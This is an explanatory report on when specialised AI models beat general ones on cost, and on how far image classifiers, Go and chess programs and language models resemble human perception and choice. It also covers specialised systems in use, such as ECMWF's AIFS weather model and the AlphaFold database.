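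The result is promising but provisional, because the tuned model's cost is an estimate, only one scheduler checked the decisions, and the company had not yet put the model into use. GPT-5.4-nano is one of OpenAI's smaller models, so the test doesn't compare a specialist with a leading general model. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B gave unusable output in 23% of cases and took a median of 14.9 seconds, so the improvement came from the training and not just from using a small model.

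### Break-even volume

The break-even volume, the number of uses after which a specialised model has paid for itself, is

N = F / (cg − cs)

where F is the cost of building the specialised model, cg is what the general model costs per use, and cs is what the specialised model costs per use. If cs is as high as cg, the specialised model never pays for itself on cost alone.

The largest part of the fixed cost, F, is often the cost of labelled examples. Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds*, describe a system at Walmart that sorts written survey responses into 16 topics. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on responses that people had labelled, and estimated that the labelling cost $11,000. Training took less than two hours. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, training on 4,000 labelled examples took 17 seconds on one chip, which leaves labelling as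 the main fixed cost.

Combining Walmart's labelling cost with the home-care agent's running costs gives an illustrative break-even volume, although the tasks differ. The saving per 1,000 decisions is between $1.90 − $0.38 = $1.52 and $7.70 − $0.19 = $7.51, so the break-even volume is between about 1.5 million and 7.2 million decisions. A chain of care agencies might make that many in a few years, but a single small agency probably wouldn't.

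Walmart's own figures lead to a similar result. GPT-3.5, the general model in the study, cost $16 to classify 10,000 responses. Even if RoBERTa cost nothing to run, Walmart would have to classify about 6.9 million responses to recover $11,000. When the researchers put 20 responses into each request, the price fell to $4.80 and the break-even volume rose to about 23 million.

The specialised model, RoBERTa, was more accurate as well as cheaper, with an F1 score of 96% against at most 83% for GPT-3.5. The most accurate system used RoBERTa to classify every response and GPT-3.5 to reclassify those on which RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5. It had an F1 score of 97.5% and cost 4.4% as much to run as GPT-3.5 alone. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the accuracy gap may not hold for current models, but firms can still combine models in this way.

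F can be very small if a general model supplies the labels. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) extracted details of brain haemorrhages from radiology reports. They paid $4.88 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to label 2,000 reports and estimated that fine-tuning an open model with 12 billion parameters cost $1.17. The tuned model's F1 score was 0.845, against 0.850 for GPT-4o, a difference well within the margin of error on 100 test reports. Running the tuned model cost about $0.00016 per report, compared with $0.0024 for GPT-4o. It therefore breaks even after $6.05 / $0.00224, or about 2,700 reports, which the researchers spread over three years at 900 a year.

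A specialised model trained on a general model's labels also learns the general model's mistakes. Both models did poorly on old haemorrhages, for example. The $6 also excludes the cost of the radiologists who checked the test reports and of the study's 19 other training runs. With all the training runs included, the researchers estimated the break-even volume at about 10,500 reports a year.

### Falling prices

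In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the home-care agent's general model became 13 times cheaper, it would cost $0.15 to $0.59 per 1,000 decisions. The table shows how this would change the break-even volume if the specialised model's cost and the $11,000 building cost stayed the same.

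| General model, per 1,000 decisions | Specialised model, per 1,000 decisions | Break-even volume now | Break-even volume after a 13-fold price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.70 | $0.19 | 1.5 million | 27 million |
| $7.70 | $0.38 | 1.5 million | 52 million |
| $1.90 | $0.19 | 6.4 million | Never |
| $1.90 | $0.38 | 7.2 million | Never |

Prices also fall while a company is still recovering its costs. Suppose a company makes a million decisions a month, pays $1.90 per 1,000 for the general model and could run a specialised one for $0.38. If prices stayed constant, it would recover the $11,000 in a little over seven months. If the general model's price instead fell steadily at Epoch AI's rate, the general model would become cheaper after about seven and a half months. By then the company would have saved about $4,250, and it would never recover the rest of the $11,000.

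This probably overstates the problem. Epoch AI's estimate describes the cheapest way to reach a given score, and a company benefits only if it keeps switching to newer models and checking that they still do the job. The specialised model's running cost should fall too, because better chips and better small models lower both costs. But if both costs fell 13-fold, so would the saving per decision, and the break-even volume would rise to between 19 million and 94 million decisions unless building the model also became cheaper. Specialised models therefore need either very large volumes or very cheap labels to break even when general models get cheaper.

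### Idle hardware and upkeep

Estimates such as Wang's assume that the specialised model's hardware is always busy. A company that rents a chip around the clock but uses it only 10% of the time pays ten times as much per decision. The home-care model would then cost $1.90 to $3.80 per 1,000 decisions, at least as much as GPT-5.4-nano at its lower price. The provider of a general model can avoid most of this waste by sharing its hardware among many customers.

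*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a single rented chip. If a company could instead buy the same service for $0.60 per million tokens, the chip would have to process about 3.7 billion tokens a month to justify its rent, well above the rate it reached in tests. Adding a second identical chip wouldn't help, because it would double the cost along with the capacity.

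Buying the hardware is still uneconomical if it is used too little. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives the example of an office that processes a million tokens a day on its own RTX 5090, a graphics card sold mainly for games. The card would take about 24 years to pay for itself. At 30 million tokens a day, it would take less than ten months.

These results depend heavily on the choice of general model. According to *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), a company can run a version of the open model Llama for about $0.24 per million tokens at full load, while Google charges $12 per million for the text that Gemini 3.1 Pro produces. Compared with that price, even fairly idle hardware can save money. But providers often charge about half the usual price for work that can wait, and as little as a tenth for prompt text they have recently processed.

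Belcak and colleagues concede that a specialised model's hardware is harder to keep busy, and that cost comparisons often leave out the staff who maintain it. They call the question unresolved, but expect better software for sharing chips among models to help.

Staff time can easily outweigh everything else in the calculation. If a hospital spent $1,000 a year on maintaining the radiology model, the model would have to process about 450,000 reports a year to break even, instead of 900. Changing requirements add to the work. An early version of the home-care agent approved only 2 of 49 carers, and a one-line change to the prompt raised that to 40. Wang estimates that retraining a small model after each such change would take days or weeks, and recommends settling the behaviour with a general model before training a specialised one.

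General models also need some upkeep. Mansuri and colleagues point out that a provider can change or withdraw a model within months, and a hospital then has to test its system again. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep the same version for as long as it likes.

### Speed and privacy

A company may choose a specialised model because it needs an answer quickly, even if it never recovers the cost of building the model. Ant International's fraud check has to finish within 250 milliseconds. At Walmart, RoBERTa classified 10,000 responses in 12 minutes, while GPT-3.5 took about six hours. The difference hardly matters for a monthly survey, but it would matter for messages that need an immediate reply.

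Making a model smaller speeds it up only up to a point. Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute more than a millisecond of the delay for each token to general-purpose software and hardware, however small the model is. Their company, Exstill, has designed a chip that runs only one model architecture, though developers can load different parameters into it for different tasks. They estimate that, with twelve users, it would produce each token 110 times faster than the B300 and use 690 times less energy. These figures come from simulations, since nobody has manufactured the chip yet, and the company stands to gain from favourable results. Still, they suggest that specialised hardware could widen the gap between small and large models.

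Privacy can also rule out a general model that runs on someone else's computers. Hospitals generally can't send identifiable patient records outside their own systems, so they may need a model that fits on hardware they already own. That model need not be specialised, because a hospital could install a general model whose parameters anyone can download.

### Cheap general models

A buyer can often avoid both the high price of a leading model and the work of building a specialised one by choosing a cheaper general model. *From Small to Large*, a medical study from November 2026, includes the price of every request to twelve models as they answered 3,076 multiple-choice questions:

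| Model | Kind of model | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General | About 88% | $3.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | General, low-priced | 86.8% | $0.32 |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 84.7% | $7.69 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | General, low-priced | About 77% | $0.20 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash was about one percentage point less accurate than GPT-5.6 Luna, at a tenth of the cost. It was also more accurate than MedGemma and 24 times cheaper per correct answer. But the comparison with MedGemma is not quite fair, because the researchers had to use a different provider for it, and that provider's prices may be a poor guide to how much computing the model needs. A hospital that ran MedGemma on its own busy hardware might pay far less.

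When the researchers removed the answer choices, the cheap model's accuracy fell to roughly 59% and GPT-5.6 Luna's to about 66%. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a cheap model look closer to a leading one than it would be in a clinic, where questions don't come with answer choices.

In the break-even calculation, cg should be the price of the cheapest general model that does the job well enough. Comparing a specialised model only with the most expensive general one makes it look like a better investment than it is. If DeepSeek V4 Flash is good enough, the saving that has to justify building a specialised replacement for GPT-5.6 Luna is less than $0.32 per 1,000 correct answers instead of $3.29.

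A general model has a further advantage when a company needs several results from the same text. *General Purpose Text Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models for Scalable Inference* (Du, Ott and colleagues, 2020) considers a website that classifies each article by topic, tone, offensiveness and so on. A small distilled model needed about one-seventh of the computation of the full model, but the site would need a separate one for each question. The full model could read the article once and pass its results to a tiny classifier for each question. With around seven questions, the shared model needed less computation than the separate distilled models and was more accurate. The models are old, but it is still true that several specialised models can together need more computation than one general model, even if each needs less by itself.

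## Experiments on whether AI systems perceive and decide as people do

Tests of accuracy and price don't show how a system reaches its answers. A developer who cares only about function might still build something humanlike, either because the human way of doing the task is best or because the training data came from people. Researchers have looked for similarities to people in image classifiers and board-game programs, which are special-purpose systems, and in language models, most of which are general-purpose.

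### Three measures of likeness

If two students both score 80% in an exam but fail different questions, they probably approached it differently. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this idea into a measure called error consistency. It starts with observed agreement, c_obs, the share of items on which two observers are either both right or both wrong. Two accurate observers will often agree by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected from chance alone is

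c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

It equals 1 if the observers are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose a person and a network each label 100 pictures and get 80 right. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they share only 5 of their 20 mistakes, they are both wrong on 5 pictures and both right on 65, so they agree on 70%. Error consistency is then (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. The table shows how error consistency rises with the number of shared mistakes when both are 80% accurate.

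| Mistakes in common | Both right | Agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 5 | 65 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 75 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |

A high score doesn't prove that two systems use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of quicksort and mergesort, which always produce the same sorted list by different steps. A score near zero is more informative, since two systems that worked the same way should find the same items difficult.

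Researchers can also compare which parts of a picture matter to people and to a network. People mark the parts that help them recognise the object, and software calculates how strongly each pixel affects the network's decision. Researchers then correlate the two maps.

Another approach uses judgements of similarity. A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and researchers check whether people find pictures with similar representations alike. They can also test how well a network's representations predict the activity of brain cells in an animal looking at the same pictures.

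### Image classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Because people and networks both label ordinary photographs very accurately, the researchers also used line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

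On the pictures with mixed shape and texture, error consistency between people averaged 0.33. Between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, it was only 0.07. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, also scored 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50. If each person and network had classified 80 of 100 pictures correctly, these scores would mean that two people shared about 9 of their 20 mistakes, a person and a network about 5, and the two networks about 15.

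So the networks were very similar to one another, even when their designs differed, but unlike people. A company that bought two such classifiers to check each other's work would catch fewer mistakes than it might expect.

Differences in accuracy may exaggerate the gap between networks and people. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, so error consistency could not exceed about 0.56 even if a network failed on every picture that people got wrong. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that such differences explain at least part of the low scores. Using choices decoded from monkeys' brain activity, it found an error consistency of 0.13 between networks and monkeys, 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between monkeys. On these data, the networks resembled one another about as much as the monkeys did, but they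 resembled the monkeys less.

In the early 2010s, researchers found that networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as cells do in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain involved in recognising objects. For several years, more accurate networks were also more humanlike in this respect, because they predicted the cells' activity better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this trend reversed at around 70% accuracy on ImageNet. At that point the best networks explained about half the variation in the cells' responses, and more accurate ones explained less.

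They found a similar reversal in a separate collection of several hundred networks. Of these, 111 matched human accuracy and 4 exceeded it. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, predicted the responses of the monkeys' cells only as well as the 2019 network MobileNetV3.

The researchers also had people play a game called ClickMe, in which they taught a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the important parts of each picture. The network closest to people explained about half the variation in what they highlighted. More accurate networks matched people less well and relied more on backgrounds, textures and watermarks. If photographs of fish often carry a watermark, for example, it helps a network label them correctly, even though a person looking for a fish would ignore it.

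Linsley and colleagues cite earlier work that points the other way, in which networks' mistakes became more like people's as accuracy improved. Maps of which pixels matter are also approximate, and Geirhos and colleagues note that some methods for producing them have proved misleading. But the reversal appears in both the brain recordings and the ClickMe maps. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity* also found, with a different measure, that networks trained on richer data were less like monkeys' brains.

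Developers can make neural networks more humanlike. Linsley and colleagues describe a method called harmonization, which trains a network to rely on the parts of a picture that people highlighted. It also improved the network's predictions of activity in monkeys' brain cells and made its response to adversarial examples more humanlike. Harmonization took extra data and deliberate effort, which few buyers of a classifier would have a reason to pay for. Linsley and colleagues suggest that non-humanlike strategies may be valuable in work that human eyes did not evolve for, such as analysing medical images.

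These classifiers are special-purpose in that they only label pictures, but many of the recent ones began as general vision models trained on huge collections of internet images. In the more accurate group, neither the size of the network nor the diversity of its training data explained how well it matched the monkeys, so broad training alone did not make the networks see as primates do.

### Go and chess programs

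Board games are unusually well suited to this test because a program can learn from the rules and results alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. Before each move, it searched possible continuations. The researchers trained its network to predict the move the search favoured and the eventual winner, which made later searches stronger.

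For comparison with the self-taught program AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting to learn. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo Zero nevertheless rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including standard sequences of moves in the corners. It later tended to play variations that nobody had known. It also learned things in a different order from people. It learned about ladders, long chases that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them early.

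Its successor AlphaZero also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi with the same method. The method is general, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well. Each trained network is therefore a special-purpose system.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Some ideas may be useful to anyone who plays chess well. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that human concepts were harder to detect in the deeper layers of another strong chess network, which produce its best play. Accuracy in detecting concepts such as control of the centre fell from up to 85% in the early layers to between 50% and 65% in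 the deeper ones. The network may not use every concept that researchers can detect in it, so these figures may overstate its likeness to human thinking.

Programs also make different mistakes from people. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) compared 200 games by programs with 200 by professionals, counting as a mistake any move at least three points worse than the best available. By this measure, programs erred on 21% of moves and professionals on 5%. But when the outcome was still undecided, the rates were 2.1% for programs and 4.4% for professionals. This is probably because a program that maximises its chance of winning has no reason to protect its margin once it is safely ahead. The best moves were those chosen by the Go program KataGo, so the comparison may favour programs of similar design.

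A system that rarely makes mistakes can still fail badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat any human, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captures the whole ring. Most amateurs can beat the attacker, but experts who learned its method used it to beat several top Go programs without a computer's help.

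Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness. In one attempt, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker searched for new traps and KataGo learned to avoid them. Afterwards, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. They then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, and it won 81% of games with another ring-shaped trap. To people, the new traps looked much like the old ones and were no harder to avoid.

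Replacing KataGo's network with a transformer, a very different design, didn't help either. The researchers therefore suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself never meets an opponent that sets traps it cannot see. The strongest version of KataGo they tested dated from May 2024, and later versions may be more robust. But a buyer would have had no warning of this weakness from KataGo's average performance, or from imagining how a strong human player might lose.

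People may be able to understand an AI system's non-humanlike knowledge. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried chess puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried a new set.

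In one puzzle, a grandmaster immediately moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a Black pawn into advancing, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king enough for White to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead.

Together, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts and did worse on 2. With only four players and no comparison group, the experiment can't rule out that they improved only because they started looking for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The selection also favoured concepts that are easy to teach, so AlphaZero may have others that no person could learn. Most of the concepts taught combined familiar elements in unfamiliar positions. Schut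 and colleagues suspect that people have fixed habits about which principles apply where, and that AlphaZero plays more flexibly because it learned without them.

### A language model trained to predict people

Language models learn from human writing, so they have a better chance of resembling people than a program that learns from the rules of Go. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wanted a single model of human behaviour in every kind of psychological experiment, and contrasted it with AlphaGo, which can do little besides play Go. They fine-tuned the general model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160.

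Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* puts the model's accuracy at up to 64%. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many options people had, so the comparison with other models is more useful.

Predicting a person's next choice is different from behaving like a person. Suppose people in an experiment repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A program that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time, but if it takes part in the experiment and follows the same rule, it will never switch options.

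*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur both on predicting a player's choices and on playing by itself. In one task, the option with the better reward changes partway through, and a good player notices and switches. Centaur predicted a simulated player's choices better than Llama did, but it did not reproduce the switch properly when it played by itself. In a card-sorting test with a hidden rule that changes without warning, it was less accurate than people and stuck to old rules more often.

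In one test in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the description of the task with "Please choose option A". A person would have chosen A every time, but Centaur kept giving the answers that were correct in the original experiment. It had apparently learned to rely on other cues in the text, such as the pattern of earlier choices. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues at the University of Bristol ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times also differed considerably from people's (University of Bristol, *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*). For example, it could recall far more digits than people can (Science, 2025).

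Other critics object to the reasoning behind Centaur. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to becoming a unified model of behaviour, not of cognition, because it specifies no mechanism and could in principle fit data from sources other than people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's outputs doesn't by itself show that a system thinks as they do, which is the same problem as with the two sorting procedures.

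A company forecasting its customers' choices may not care about this as long as the forecasts are accurate. The changed instructions matter more, because they suggest that Centaur could fail when a new situation only looks like one of the old experiments. Centaur is also a general model adapted to one job, predicting choices, so even here a developer had to specialise a model to make it behave more like people.

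### Convergence among models and convergence on people

General models can match some human judgements without such training. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* tested models from the GPT-4 family, including one that also accepts images, on how strongly people associate particular colours with particular concepts. The models could estimate people's answers even though they weren't built for the task. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding from brain recordings. When people look at a scene, activity in the brain areas that handle the more abstract aspects of vision partly matches a language model's representation of a written description of that scene.

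In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. It holds that as AI models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one model learned from pictures and another from text. The reasoning is that if the world has one structure, every good enough learner will find it.

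How much networks converge depends on what one compares. Two networks may both match a picture of a dog most closely to a picture of a wolf, but differ on whether the dog is closer to a bus or to a tree. Such networks share near neighbours but not an overall arrangement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for the higher similarity scores that larger models, and comparisons across more layers, can produce by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still had more neighbours in common after the correction, but the trend towards a common overall arrangement largely disappeared.

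In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction may have removed a real trend. The scores came from whichever layers matched best, and correcting a maximum of this kind can hide growing similarity. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement is converging.

Some similarity may come from the models' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using a measure on which identical arrangements score 1. Trained models scored 0.61 with one another, while untrained models with random parameters scored 0.86, so training had made the models less alike. The remaining similarity was mostly in how they took in a problem, not in how they worked out an answer, and it was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

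Even complete convergence among models would not make them humanlike. The image classifiers that Geirhos and colleagues tested made much the same mistakes as each other, but very different mistakes from people. Convergence would also reduce variety in the market, since a company using three general models from different developers would have three systems with similar strengths and weaknesses.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains and models are converging on the same representation, larger models should match brain activity better than smaller ones, and so should models that have learned a wider range of tasks or work with both text and images. The decline that Linsley and colleagues found in vision networks is evidence against such a general trend. But they compared mostly image classifiers with individual cells in monkeys, while Doerig and colleagues compared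 language models with people's responses to whole scenes. Models could come to represent what a scene contains as people do while identifying the objects in it differently. *MAME*, an experiment with pictures altered in response to people's judgements, found something similar within a single network, which matched people well on the more abstract features of a picture but poorly on the early processing of fine detail.

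## Special-purpose software in daily use

Weather centres, biology laboratories, social networks and hospitals use AI systems that do one kind of job. If an organisation keeps running such a system for years, the design evidently works well enough to stay in use. That doesn't show that a general model would have done worse, since the organisation usually hasn't tried one on the same work. It may also keep a system because replacing it would be expensive or because a regulator has approved it.

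The table describes four kinds of system that are in use now.

| System | Input | Output | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | The atmosphere now and six hours ago | The atmosphere six hours from now | Small squared errors |
| Protein-structure predictor | A protein's sequence and similar sequences from other organisms | The position of each atom, with confidence estimates | Closeness to structures measured in laboratories |
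| Advertising ranker | A user's past behaviour and details of an ad | The chance of a click or a purchase | Accurate predictions of what users did |
| Mammogram reader | X-ray images of the breasts | A risk score and marks on suspicious areas | Agreement with known diagnoses |

### Weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works for 35 countries, runs a learned model called AIFS alongside its older physics-based system, IFS. IFS uses equations for processes such as air flow and heating to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AIFS has learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. Both are special-purpose software, so where AIFS forecasts better than IFS, it is outperforming another special-purpose system.

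AIFS takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours earlier, including temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels, on a grid with points about a quarter of a degree apart. It predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as part of the input for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and about two and a half minutes on a single graphics chip, according to Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*. The developers first trained the model to predict six hours ahead, using a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022. They then trained it to forecast from its own predictions, up to 72 hours ahead. Training took about three days in total.

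AIFS is trained to minimise its average squared error, which affects how it handles extremes. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30°C or 40°C. A forecast of 35°C is always 5 degrees out, so its average squared error is 25. A forecast of 40°C is either right or 10 degrees out, so its average squared error is 50. Training therefore pushes AIFS towards forecasting 35°C, a temperature that won't occur. For the same reason, AIFS predicts too few heavy falls of rain and too many half-cloudy skies, when real skies are more often clear or overcast.

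AIFS beats the physics-based system, IFS, on most other measures. In tests on the weather of 2023, Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS was 12 to 24 hours ahead in the middle of the forecast range, so its six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast from IFS. They were testing their own model, but their employer, ECMWF, also developed IFS.

An earlier version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall. The developers added a final step that turns negative values into zero, and another that caps the rain from one type of cloud at the total rainfall. When they retrained the model without the step that prevents negative total rainfall, most of the improvement in its rain forecasts disappeared. Sutton warned that building human knowledge into a system eventually holds it back, but this very small amount of built-in knowledge has helped so far.

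AIFS, ECMWF's AI weather forecasting system, became fully operational in February 2025, with staff supporting it around the clock. In July 2025, ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the forecast is. ECMWF (2025) reports that the ensemble version outperforms physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. It also runs over ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

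Part of the energy saving comes from producing less detail. The learned ensemble's grid points are 31 km apart, while those of IFS, the physics-based ensemble, are 9 km apart, so IFS has about 12 times as many points over the same area. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a paper on an experimental ECMWF model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead, reports that the model used about 200 times less energy than IFS. But the IFS run had roughly 80 times as many points, with about 10 times as many across the globe and nearly 8 times as many vertical levels. The extra detail may be worth little at that range, because the learned model matched IFS in skill from the second week to the sixth, according to ECMWF's news article on the model, also titled *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). The finer grid is more useful for forecasting tomorrow's weather in a place such as a narrow valley.

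Researchers have disagreed about whether learned models can forecast extreme weather. A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found that learned models underestimated record-breaking heat compared with a physics-based model. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that such studies mostly compared different kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts an average, while a single run of a physics-based model forecasts one possible outcome, which may be extreme. They therefore compared whole ensembles, using two learned models from Google DeepMind and the weather of 2022. They defined a record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day.

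| Ensemble | Share of records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 11–21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The ideal value in the last column is 1. IFS forecast too few records, and too many after the correction, which many weather services apply in some form. The learned models came close to the right number. The study covers only heat in a single year, so it doesn't settle the question for storms or heavy rain, and it didn't test AIFS.

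AIFS still depends on the physics-based system. It starts each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere, which IFS makes by combining observations with a short forecast of its own. Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that a planned change to this estimate would increase the first version's temperature errors by up to 20%. They had to fine-tune the second version on data from the changed system before both the new version and the changed system went into service in May 2026. A company faces the same kind of upkeep when its requirements change and its small language model needs retraining. In *From observations to forecasts* (2026), ECMWF describes a prototype it is testing that forecasts directly from observations. The prototype uses only some of the available observations so far, but if it succeeds, the learned model could work without IFS.

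The second version of AIFS adds forecasts of waves and snow cover to those of the atmosphere, and its errors in wave height are about 10% smaller than those of IFS. Another prototype also covers sea ice and the surface of the ocean, so that one model can learn how wind, water and ice affect one another (ECMWF's *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (2026)). With the May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF also stopped running four experimental learned models from other developers (Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather) and replaced them with versions of AIFS.

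Yet it trains separate models for different jobs. The models share a design, but no single set of parameters has suited every forecast. The six-week model forecasts in 24-hour steps instead of six-hour ones, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. It also includes more of the upper atmosphere, where some slow changes begin that affect the weather weeks later.

General models do not yet compete seriously at producing weather forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey published in August, found no agent built on a language model that matched the specialised weather models in numerical prediction. Such agents instead help people interpret warnings and organise a response. The survey recommends testing them on that work while keeping the numerical forecast the same, so that nobody mistakes better coordination for a more accurate forecast.

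ECMWF is also preparing for general agents to fetch its forecasts. ECMWF's *From question to forecast* (2026) describes how staff asked an agent to plot the temperature over Italy for the next seven days, using seven datasets from six providers. Without guidance, the agent ran into 27 recorded obstacles, 19 of them involving software tools and documentation. The staff have since written small packages of instructions and scripts that tell an agent which service to use and how to request data. Kaura suggested a similar arrangement in reply to Kelly, in which general systems use specialised ones.

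### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read a protein's sequence of amino acids far more easily than they can measure its shape. When DeepMind's AlphaFold database opened in 2021, the main public archive held about 180,000 measured structures of some 55,000 different proteins, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. Biologists had recorded almost 220 million sequences, so they had measured the shape of about one known protein in 4,000.

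AlphaFold 2, the version used for the database, starts from a protein's amino acid sequence, written as a string of letters. Software first searches for similar sequences in other organisms and lines them up. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one often needs a matching change in the other. A neural network repeatedly processes the lined-up sequences and a table with an entry for every pair of positions. For a protein of 300 amino acids, that table has 90,000 entries. The last part of the network gives each amino acid a position and an orientation in space, then calculates the coordinates of the atoms from these. The network feeds its result back in as an additional input several times to refine it.

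DeepMind trained AlphaFold on measured structures, penalising it according to how far the atoms in its predictions were from their true positions. AlphaFold was also trained to estimate its own errors, both for each amino acid and for the position of each part of the protein relative to the others. Biologists need both estimates because AlphaFold may accurately predict the shapes of two parts but not how they fit together.

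The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database grew from about 300,000 predicted structures in 2021 to over 214 million. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* reports that other standard resources, such as UniProt for protein sequences and Ensembl for genomes, now include the predictions. A researcher who looks up a protein in one of these resources can see its predicted shape without running any AI. Few people may ever look at most of the structures, so the total overstates actual use. But the people who maintain these resources chose to include the predictions, which is good evidence that biologists find them useful. The database was also still being maintained in 2025, when *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues) described a new interface and updated coverage.

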